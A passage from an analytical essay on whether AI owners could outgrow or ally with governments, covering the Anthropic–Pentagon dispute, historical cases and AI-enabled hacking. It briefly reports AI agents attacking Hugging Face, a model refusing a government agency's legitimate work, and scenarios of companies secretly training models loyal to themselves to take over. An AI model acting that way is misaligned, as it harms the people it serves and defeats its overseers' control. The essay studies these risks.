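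| A contract to use a company's models | Loses access after the notice period, or immediately if he broke the terms | Loses access when the state orders the company to stop | Relies on the company's defences, but may be able to switch to another |
| Chips, model files and robots on his own land | Keeps what he has, without new chips, parts or updates | Can lose his power supply, his imports and finally the site | Can lose the whole site at once |

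Of these assets, shares are the least vulnerable to drones, but they are also the least useful in a fight, and they depend on the state. In 2022, Western governments froze the bank accounts, houses and yachts of many Russian billionaires within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. Despite their wealth and excellent lawyers, some are still trying to get their property back.

A wealthy person who rents the best models can use them only as long as the company wants him as a customer, and the company decides which abilities he gets. OpenAI, for example, offers its strongest hacking abilities only to a small group of approved users, and Anthropic has fallen out even with the Pentagon over what the military may do with its models.

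Only owners who physically control their chips could keep using them if a supplier cut them off, but that control loses value quickly because chips break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and chip problems caused more than half of the interruptions. An isolated owner would need spare chips and people who could install them.

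He would also fall behind in computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. At that rate, an owner who matched the leader when his suppliers cut him off would have about a sixth of the leader's computing power two years later. If computing power translated directly into force, his chance of beating the leader under the contest function would be 14% at a decisiveness of 1 and about 2% at a decisiveness of 2. It surely doesn't translate so directly, but he would also have trouble replacing his robots and explosives.

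An owner could combine the three positions and spread them over several countries. This would protect him against any single supplier or government, but he would have more sites to defend, and more governments could each seize part of his holdings.

### What anyone can buy

However, control over AI may not last. Some companies publish their models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the files that make up the model and run them on their own computers. A company can't recall those files once thousands of people have copied them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) estimated that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. It measured the gap with an index that combines the results of many tests, and compared the average gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

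Such a model can run without a giant data centre. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, takes up about 600 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and uses about 10 kilowatts of power, which a small diesel generator could supply. A moderately rich person could own a dozen of these servers and run the model without needing an AI company's permission.

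A four-month lag matters little for watching cameras or planning patrols. It could matter much more in a direct contest between AI systems, especially if AI sped up research so much that a few months' lead equaled years of progress at today's pace. The lag could also grow if the leading companies kept their best models to themselves or stopped competitors from training on their models' outputs, which OpenAI accused Musk's companies of doing.

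Weapons are spreading in a similar way. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024, many of which were small attack drones that cost around $500 each. Hundreds of workshops assembled them from parts that anyone could order online, most of which came from China. In 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered a first batch of 1,000 drones built from Ukrainian components, so a determined buyer can partly escape that dependence on China, though Vyriy had a national industry around it and an army as its customer.

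Open models and cheap drones weaken suppliers' power to refuse a buyer, most of all when the buyer is a small force. They do less for an owner's security, because his enemies can download the same model and order the same motors. A monopoly supplier who sold only to him would give him an advantage over everyone else, but he would have to trust that supplier to keep to that arrangement. If suppliers sell to everybody, they cannot easily cut him off, but his only advantage is that he can buy more.

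## If AI owners and a government fell out, who would win?

Open models and cheap drones help an AI owner least against his own government. The government can buy the same things with a bigger budget, and it can change the law, cancel his permits, freeze his accounts and arrest him. The owner of an AI company has some leverage, mainly because the government may need what he sells. A dispute would probably start with contracts and lawyers, so comparing his fortune with the military budget is a poor way to predict the result.

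### What each side holds

| Who holds it | Means of pressure | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Cancelling contracts and barring a supplier | It has to find another supplier |
| Government | Permits for exports, power, rockets and radio | Courts may overturn a refusal, and the country loses the output |
| Government | Orders to supply, or outright seizure | Engineers may quit or do poor work |
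| Government | Police, prisons and the army | Officers may refuse orders they think unlawful |
| Owner | A product the state depends on | Rivals sell something nearly as good |
| Owner | Expertise in building and running AI | AI that does research makes the experts easier to replace |
| Owner | Money for lawyers and political campaigns | The state can freeze it |
| Owner | The threat to move abroad | Data centres cannot move, and the next government may be no kinder |

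How much a government needs one AI company depends on how good the next best supplier is. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's AI is worth 100 a year to the government and its best rival's is worth 90. Losing the first company would then cost the government only 10 a year, however important AI is to it, so it would not concede much to keep the company. If the rival's AI were worth only 20, the loss would be 80, and the company could ask for a great deal.

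Moving abroad is harder for an AI company than for most software firms. The engineers could leave, and a frontier model's files would fit on a few hard drives, but the chips, most of which are in the United States, would stay behind. The American government could also forbid the export of the files and any new chips, or stop the owner from leaving the country.

AI owners may lose the protection that their staff's expertise gives them against seizure. A government that seized an AI company today might get the chips but find few people willing to improve the models. If AI systems did most of the research, a government that seized the computers would also get the systems needed to continue it.

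American law gives the government strong powers short of seizure. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. Seizing a company is harder. President Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no such power, and he gave them back. The mill owners were safe only because one branch of government restrained another, and Congress could have given Truman the power to seize the mills.

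### The East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. According to Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy*, it later raised an army, waged wars, collected taxes and governed territory. Its victory at Plassey in 1757 gave it power over the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century, the company had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

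Yet Parliament tightened its hold on the company as it grew. In 1772 the company ran short of cash and asked the government for a loan. The next year it got £1.4 million, along with a law that gave ministers some say over its rule in India. In 1783 it helped defeat a bill that would have put commissioners in charge of it. The bill failed largely because King George III wanted to bring down the ministers behind it, and an act of 1784 still created a government board to supervise the company. Parliament also set new conditions each time the company's charter came up for renewal, every twenty years. It ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and made the company stop trading altogether in 1833, leaving it to govern India on Britain's behalf.

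In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army rebelled. Regular British troops helped put down the rising, and the next year Parliament transferred the company's territory and soldiers to the Crown. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the company, drafted its petition against the change, but the company could do little else to resist. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, subject to Parliament's authority, while its soldiers were in India and many of them had just tried to overthrow it.

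The shareholders still did well. The act of 1833 had promised them 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes, and when the government bought them out in 1874, it paid twice the face value of their stock. They kept their money because the government that took their army and their control of India also kept its promises to investors.

The Daily Sabah column calls SpaceX a new East India Company that is far more powerful and less open to outside control. The comparison is right about dependence, since armies now rely on Starlink, but the claim about control seems wrong. In the eighteenth century, letters from London took about six months to reach India, so the company's officials could fight a war before anyone in Britain heard of it. SpaceX governs nobody, and it launches its rockets from American soil with the US government's permission.

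### Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky had money, political friends and a business his country depended on, but no army. In 1995 he gained control of Yukos, a state oil company, for a little over $300 million, in an auction his own bank helped run. By 2003 Yukos pumped about a fifth of Russia's oil, and he was the richest man in the country. He financed opposition parties, complained about corruption to President Putin in a televised meeting, and discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company.

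Armed officers arrested Khodorkovsky on his plane at a Siberian airport in October 2003. Several people had warned him to leave Russia, but he had stayed. The tax authorities then billed Yukos for more than $20 billion in unpaid taxes and penalties. Courts froze its assets, which made the bills harder to pay, and in December 2004 the state auctioned its main oil-producing unit. An unknown company won the auction, and the state oil firm Rosneft bought that company within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody, until Putin pardoned him in 2013 and he left for Germany.

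The motive is still disputed. Russian officials said Yukos had cheated on its taxes, and it had used shelters in low-tax regions of Russia, as other oil companies had. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2011 that Russia had denied Yukos a fair hearing and imposed excessive penalties, but it did not find that a political motive had been proven. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded in 2014 that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt the company, and awarded its majority shareholders about $50 billion. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in 2025 and has refused to pay.

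Russian officers arrested Khodorkovsky on a warrant, and the state took his company through tax bills and an auction. He needed a court in Russia that would rule against the president, and more guards could not have made up for the lack of one. Leaving early did protect his partners who had already moved abroad. They lost the oil fields, but they stayed free and kept the money they had outside Russia.

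### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for military customers, who by January 2026 could use Claude for purposes such as offensive hacking. But it kept two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while the restrictions were in force, so it had not treated them as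 a danger.

That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

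Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would do one of two things. He would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and cutting it off from military business, or he would treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

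Amodei publicly refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal notices followed in early March under section 3252, a military procurement statute, and section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that the supply chain label has traditionally applied to foreign adversaries and that the quarrel peaked on the eve of the American war with Iran.

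The Pentagon cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems, but it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So the government could replace its supplier, but not immediately.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March because the two designations rested on separate legal authority. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco sided with Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the appeals judges, who weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the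 military gets AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of their order.

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by doing so without first giving it a hearing. She also ruled that Hegseth had broken the military procurement statute and acted arbitrarily.

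Her reasoning was based on how little evidence the government had. Its whole case was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. The government backed away from this claim in court, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin did not believe they feared sabotage, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic just after the ban, and the government was still discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

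The government also cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Still, this was a small example of a model refusing work that a government customer considered legitimate.

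The best case against Lin's decision is Thayer's (2026) *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that judges may review national security decisions, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A general planning an attack does have reason to care whether the supplier will let the software be used.

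The appeals court in Washington took a similar view on 25 September and upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant because the law was about what a supplier does, not why. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also raised the possibility of an overly constrained model shutting down during a military operation.

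Much depended on the word "manipulate" in the statute, which covers a supplier who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the word to mean arrange, operate or control, which requires no bad motive. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to hear Anthropic first, reasoning that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind, and rejected the retaliation claim.

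Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, almost certainly arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that it did, but that would put her on the majority's side of the main question, and Anthropic's lawyers cite her dissent in their favour.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin considered whether Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and the evidence was that it could not. Katsas considered what Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which it plainly controls. But every AI company trains its models to behave in some ways and not others. In a petition for rehearing on 13 October (quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), Anthropic therefore argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile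 foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. If Anthropic is right about the effect, the majority's ruling gives the Pentagon leverage over all its AI suppliers.

On 18 November, the government urged the full court not to rehear the case, arguing that it raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by that date.

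### Who won

The Pentagon got what it most wanted. It no longer has to deal with Anthropic's two restrictions, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for it. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government could blacklist Anthropic because it had other suppliers, as in the earlier example where the rival's AI is worth 90.

Anthropic kept its restrictions, though, and the rest of its business. Lin blocked the ban across the federal government and the order telling contractors to avoid the company altogether. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it. Amodei remained free and kept criticising the government, whereas Khodorkovsky was sent to a Siberian prison camp.

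Anthropic also had allies. The court record in Washington lists briefs supporting it from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, technology trade groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball was among the supporters, some months before he joined OpenAI. A court that rules against a president needs people to accept its authority, and such public support makes the court harder to ignore.

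This was still a mild quarrel. Anthropic offered to leave, and nobody tried to seize its models or its owners' shares. The dispute is good evidence of the government's power as a customer, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a company refused to supply the only AI that could do a vital job. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic suggests the government would at least consider force.

### How likely is a takeover by a few people?

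*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The post, written under a pseudonym, appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

The figure assumes that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that both assumptions hold would get a probability of about 9% from these routes, and would have to consider separately what happens if the AI doesn't do what its controllers intend.

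Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates these routes lower mainly because a company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

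These numbers are mostly guesswork, and nonplus is open about it. They mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates, but about narrower questions. Breaking up a question this way can expose a bad assumption, but it also compounds small disagreements about the parts. If a takeover needs three steps in a row, and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has succeeded, the whole route has a 12.5% chance. At 40% for each step it falls to 6.4%, and at 60% it rises to 21.6%. Two careful people could easily differ by that much about events that have never happened.

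The order of the routes is more trustworthy than the numbers, because history somewhat supports the reason behind it. Governments easily beat both the East India Company and Yukos. But both companies sold things their governments could replace or take over.

The 23% estimate also leaves out a world where 3,000 billionaires live safely behind robot guards while everyone else stays poor, because more than 25 people would be in control. A low chance of takeover therefore does not rule out entrenched wealth.

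### When owners and rulers join forces

A ruler and an AI owner may both do better by cooperating than by fighting. The owner can supply systems for surveillance, propaganda and war. The ruler can offer contracts, permits and low taxes, and can make trouble for the owner's competitors. Cooperating removes the main threat to each of them, and most of the people who lose from the deal have no say in it.

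Elections could continue throughout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described a future in which people vote for whoever offers them the best material benefits and are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This would be a much more extreme version of today's political spending, and it wouldn't require any soldier to disobey an order. It would also be hard to recognise, because a country with well-paid voters and influential donors looks much the same from outside whether or not the voters could still change how it is run.

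Some critics think AI owners and the US government have already begun to form an alliance. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. In his view, it turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy. He describes the document fairly, but governments often accept weak voluntary codes from industries they do not share power with. Anthropic also signed the accord, four days after losing in Washington, and the government was still fighting the company in court seven weeks later.

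Such alliances may not last. Khodorkovsky acquired Yukos when President Boris Yeltsin's government sold state companies cheaply to a few bankers, who then helped finance Yeltsin's re-election in 1996. The bargain protected them while Yeltsin needed their support. His successor, who did not, offered to leave their fortunes alone if they stayed out of politics. Most of those who accepted stayed rich. Owners can therefore keep a fortune this way for decades, but on terms that the ruler sets and can change.

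AI could reverse this dependence if the owner kept some control over the systems he supplied. A ruler whose army ran on one company's models would have to stay on good terms with that company, much as Ukraine has to with SpaceX. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines a chief executive who secretly makes his models loyal to himself. He then gets the government to merge his competitors into his company and uses AI to sway public opinion. The state ends up doing what he wants, so he never fights it. A ruler who understood this danger would insist on inspecting the models or training his own. The alliance would then give the owner little protection once the army had its robots.

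### Could a company outgrow its state?

AI companies are small compared with large countries. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. A company at 1% would have to grow 25-fold relative to everyone else to match a country at 25%. Even if it doubled in relative size every year, this would take between four and five years, and the government could tax it, break it up or take it over in that time.

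Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that capability could grow much faster than income. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another, so a customer who distrusts one can switch to another. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. The leader's systems might then be so much better that no other AI could guard against them, and everyone would have to rely on the leading company to protect them from its own systems.

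Cotra describes two ways the company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the army while training it to put the company's orders first, which would in effect fill the government with double agents. Or it could sell nothing and use its best systems to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

A company that built its own weapons would need factories, materials and test sites, all on some government's territory. Inspectors or satellites could spot them, and police could close them while the company still had few weapons. A company that sold disloyal AI to the army would not need its own factories, since the government would pay for the robots. Selling disloyal AI therefore looks like the more dangerous plan, although the army could reduce the risk by buying from several companies, as long as more than one made good enough AI.

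Much would depend on how quickly the government acted. It cut off Anthropic only three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, but that dispute was public and the Pentagon knew exactly what it objected to. OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and officials outside a company would probably take even longer to learn that its unreleased models had pulled far ahead. The courts took about six months to reach final judgments in Anthropic's case. That is quick for a lawsuit, but with growth as fast as Cotra has in mind, the balance of power might change before judges ruled.

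A reader's comment under Cotra's essay predicts that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies first, and that the executive branch will then control whose values the models follow. This seems more likely than a company winning, since Hegseth readily threatened compulsion over two contract terms. Nationalisation would protect the state from the owner, but it would also give one president the sort of obedient workforce that Davidson and colleagues fear. Dean Ball recalls David Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them, but a government with its own automated army might be the first that could rule without that support.

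Amodei says he shares this worry. In a September CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the interviewer asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He answered that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred some form of joint oversight by several elected governments, but said this would take years, which may be longer than Cotra's scenario allows.

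## Who would get the best defence against hacking and engineered disease?

Few AI owners will have to fight their own government, but all of them are vulnerable to hacking and disease. AI is already changing defences against hacking and may soon change defences against disease. Both threats spread easily from one victim to the next, so protecting one household can make its neighbours safer or put them in more danger.

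### Finding flaws first

Most software contains mistakes, called vulnerabilities, that let an outsider crash it, read its data or take control of it. An attacker uses a vulnerability by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the mistake. The software's maker can fix the mistake with a patch, but the patch protects only the computers where it is installed. A vulnerability the maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

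An AI model that finds unknown software flaws (zero-days) is most useful to whoever gets it first. Software makers that had it first could repair the flaws before criminals found them; otherwise, criminals could use it to break into computers until somebody noticed. Once both have equally good models, the advantage goes to whoever acts faster on what the models find.

Anthropic had such a model by the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days (previously unknown flaws), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another, in video software, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million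 times without catching the flaw. Anthropic chose these examples itself, but says the software's maintainers have patched both flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, independently measured the threat using a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 out of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's best result later rose to 6 out of 10. The same model also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 out of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

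The AI Security Institute also had to raise its estimate of how fast models were improving. In November 2025 it thought that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. But because nobody was defending the simulated networks and setting off alarms carried no penalty, the results are good evidence about neglected networks and only weak evidence about well-defended ones, such as a large bank's.

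The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies charge). At Anthropic's list prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, an attempt that used them all would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. A skilled person might do 20 hours of work for a similar amount, so these attacks were not especially cheap. But a criminal who could never recruit a thousand skilled people could still run a thousand copies of a model.

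### Who got the tools

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. It first gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. OpenAI announced a restricted hacking model a week later, and both companies widened access during the year.

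| Date in 2026 | Tool | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders |
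| 1 September | The full hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra | A small group that includes the US government |
| 6 October | Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocked requests | Verified organisations and individuals, in three tiers |

Anthropic chose recipients by how much damage an attack on their software could do. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI relied more on identity checks. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and describes a programme for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's most permissive tools still went to far fewer people. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reserves GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as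 authorised test attacks, although that model was mainly more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5, not more capable.

By October, Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a government identity document can apply for the lowest tier. Applicants can usually expect an answer in two days. Only organisations can apply for the upper two tiers, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest with the US government. A billionaire applying as an individual would therefore be limited to the lowest tier, the same one open to an amateur bug hunter.

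He could get round this limit by hiring a security company, so wealth helps mainly by paying for experts. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists firms, such as Accenture and CrowdStrike, that can use the restricted models on a client's behalf without giving the client the models.

The first round of access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview left out some organisations that millions of people rely on. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the main American agency for protecting civilian networks had no access. The National Security Agency had it, although the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had blacklisted Anthropic. Companies that run industrial and water systems complained about being excluded, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). GARP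 (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that the governor of the Bank of England said at the end of May that British banks had still not arranged access.

Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program, covered power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most governments and central banks could become dependent on American companies for their security. FinDev Gateway (2026), a website about financial services for poor people, had found it unclear whether the protection would reach small lenders and mobile-money companies in developing countries.

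Approved users could also lose access. According to Anthropic, the US government at one point issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards.

### Smith's arms race

The economist Noah Smith thinks that selling AI to both attackers and defenders could make a few companies extremely rich. His April 2026 Noahpinion essay, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, starts with the contest between hackers and their targets. If attackers use a powerful model, defenders probably need one at least as good, and neither side can safely stop buying. Even if attackers can't get the best models, defenders have to buy them to find flaws before attackers do. Smith expects similar races in trading, lawsuits and advertising, and worries that the profits could leave a small number of people with most of the economy's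 purchasing power.

The contest function depends only on the ratio of the two budgets, so if attacker and defender both double their spending on AI, their odds stay the same but the AI company sells twice as much.

OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. It also subsidises some of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support, which the company hopes recipients will use within six months. The programme starts with American utilities, local governments, community banks and other organisations with small security budgets. Divided among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments alone, the money would come to about $11,000 each. The subsidy is useful now, but some recipients may later become paying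 customers.

Smith's race would be less profitable if cheaper models were good enough. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes a security company, Aisle, that combines commercial and open models to find bugs at a fraction of the usual cost. Aisle has an obvious interest in this claim, but the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months on hacking tasks, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to deal with OpenAI's agents after Anthropic's models refused to help. Criminals can get open-weight models too, so early users of the closed models have only a few months to prepare.

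### One repair for everybody

Defenders can share what they find, which is a better answer to Smith. Suppose it costs $20,000 to find and fix a flaw in a program that 100,000 organisations use. If each did this separately, they would spend $2 billion in total. If one does it and publishes the patch, a village clinic gets the same repair as JPMorganChase, and the cost averages 20 cents per organisation.

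Much of the world's software allows this kind of sharing. OpenAI cites an estimate that 70–90% of modern software relies on open source, code that anyone may read, use and improve. AI companies have put some money into repairing it. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when it announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers another $35 million in free use. Companies still have to check the software they wrote themselves and how they set up their networks, so Smith's race continues on a smaller scale.

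Poor users benefit from a patch only after installing it, and until then its release can put them in more danger. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack whoever still has the old one. AI makes this comparison easier.

Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws listed by the American government as being exploited by hackers. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for such flaws within five days. These figures don't separate small organisations from large ones, but a British government survey of firms' policies, which are only a rough guide to what firms do, gives some idea of the difference. The share of businesses with a policy of installing security updates within 14 days fell from 43% in 2021 to 31% in 2023, mostly because of changes among the smallest firms.

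Delays in installing patches can do great harm. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, two months after Microsoft had released a patch that would have protected most of their computers. Industrial equipment is even harder to patch, because operators often can't take it offline and depend on the manufacturer for changes. A spokesperson for the European Union's cybersecurity agency told S&P Global that current methods of reporting flaws and distributing patches could become structurally inadequate.

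Automatic updates solve much of the problem for ordinary people. A billionaire's new iPhone and his cleaner's get the same security fix at about the same time. But cheap phones often stop receiving updates sooner, and patches don't stop a thief who has the password. Axios reports that only about a quarter of the attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees in Verizon's 2026 report exploited a vulnerability.

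### Unequal agents

The other contests that Smith mentions have no equivalent of a patch. If a landlord's AI writes a better legal argument, the tenant's AI can't respond with a fix that helps them both. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people have unequal access to AI agents, whether in availability, quality or quantity. A person may have no agent that works in his language, a slower or less reliable agent than his opponent's, or one agent against a thousand.

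For a rich user, having many agents is more like having a workforce than owning a better computer. The agents can pursue several approaches to a problem at once and negotiate directly with other people's agents. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results, especially on hard tasks. But the gains shrink quickly when the agents are too alike, so a thousand copies of one model may be much less useful than a thousand lawyers.

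Cheap agents could also reduce existing inequalities. Someone who could never afford a lawyer might gain more from a basic agent than a billionaire gains from a slightly better one. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. That seems plausible, though they acknowledge that much of this inequality has not yet been measured. For owners, the most valuable uses would probably include tax disputes and lawsuits, where they already have an advantage.

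### Walls against a virus

AI could make engineered disease more likely by giving more people expert knowledge. The AI Security Institute reports that frontier models far surpass people with doctorates on its biology questions, and have become considerably better at planning experiments and fixing laboratory problems. It cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the help an experienced researcher can give in a laboratory. Some AI companies also restrict their models' help with dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests and passes them to an older model.

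A rich household can reduce its own risk from an outbreak with filtered air, a stock of masks and medicines, or a shelter with months of food. Governments can slow or stop the outbreak itself by detecting it early, for example by testing sewage for traces of a virus, and by paying for vaccines.

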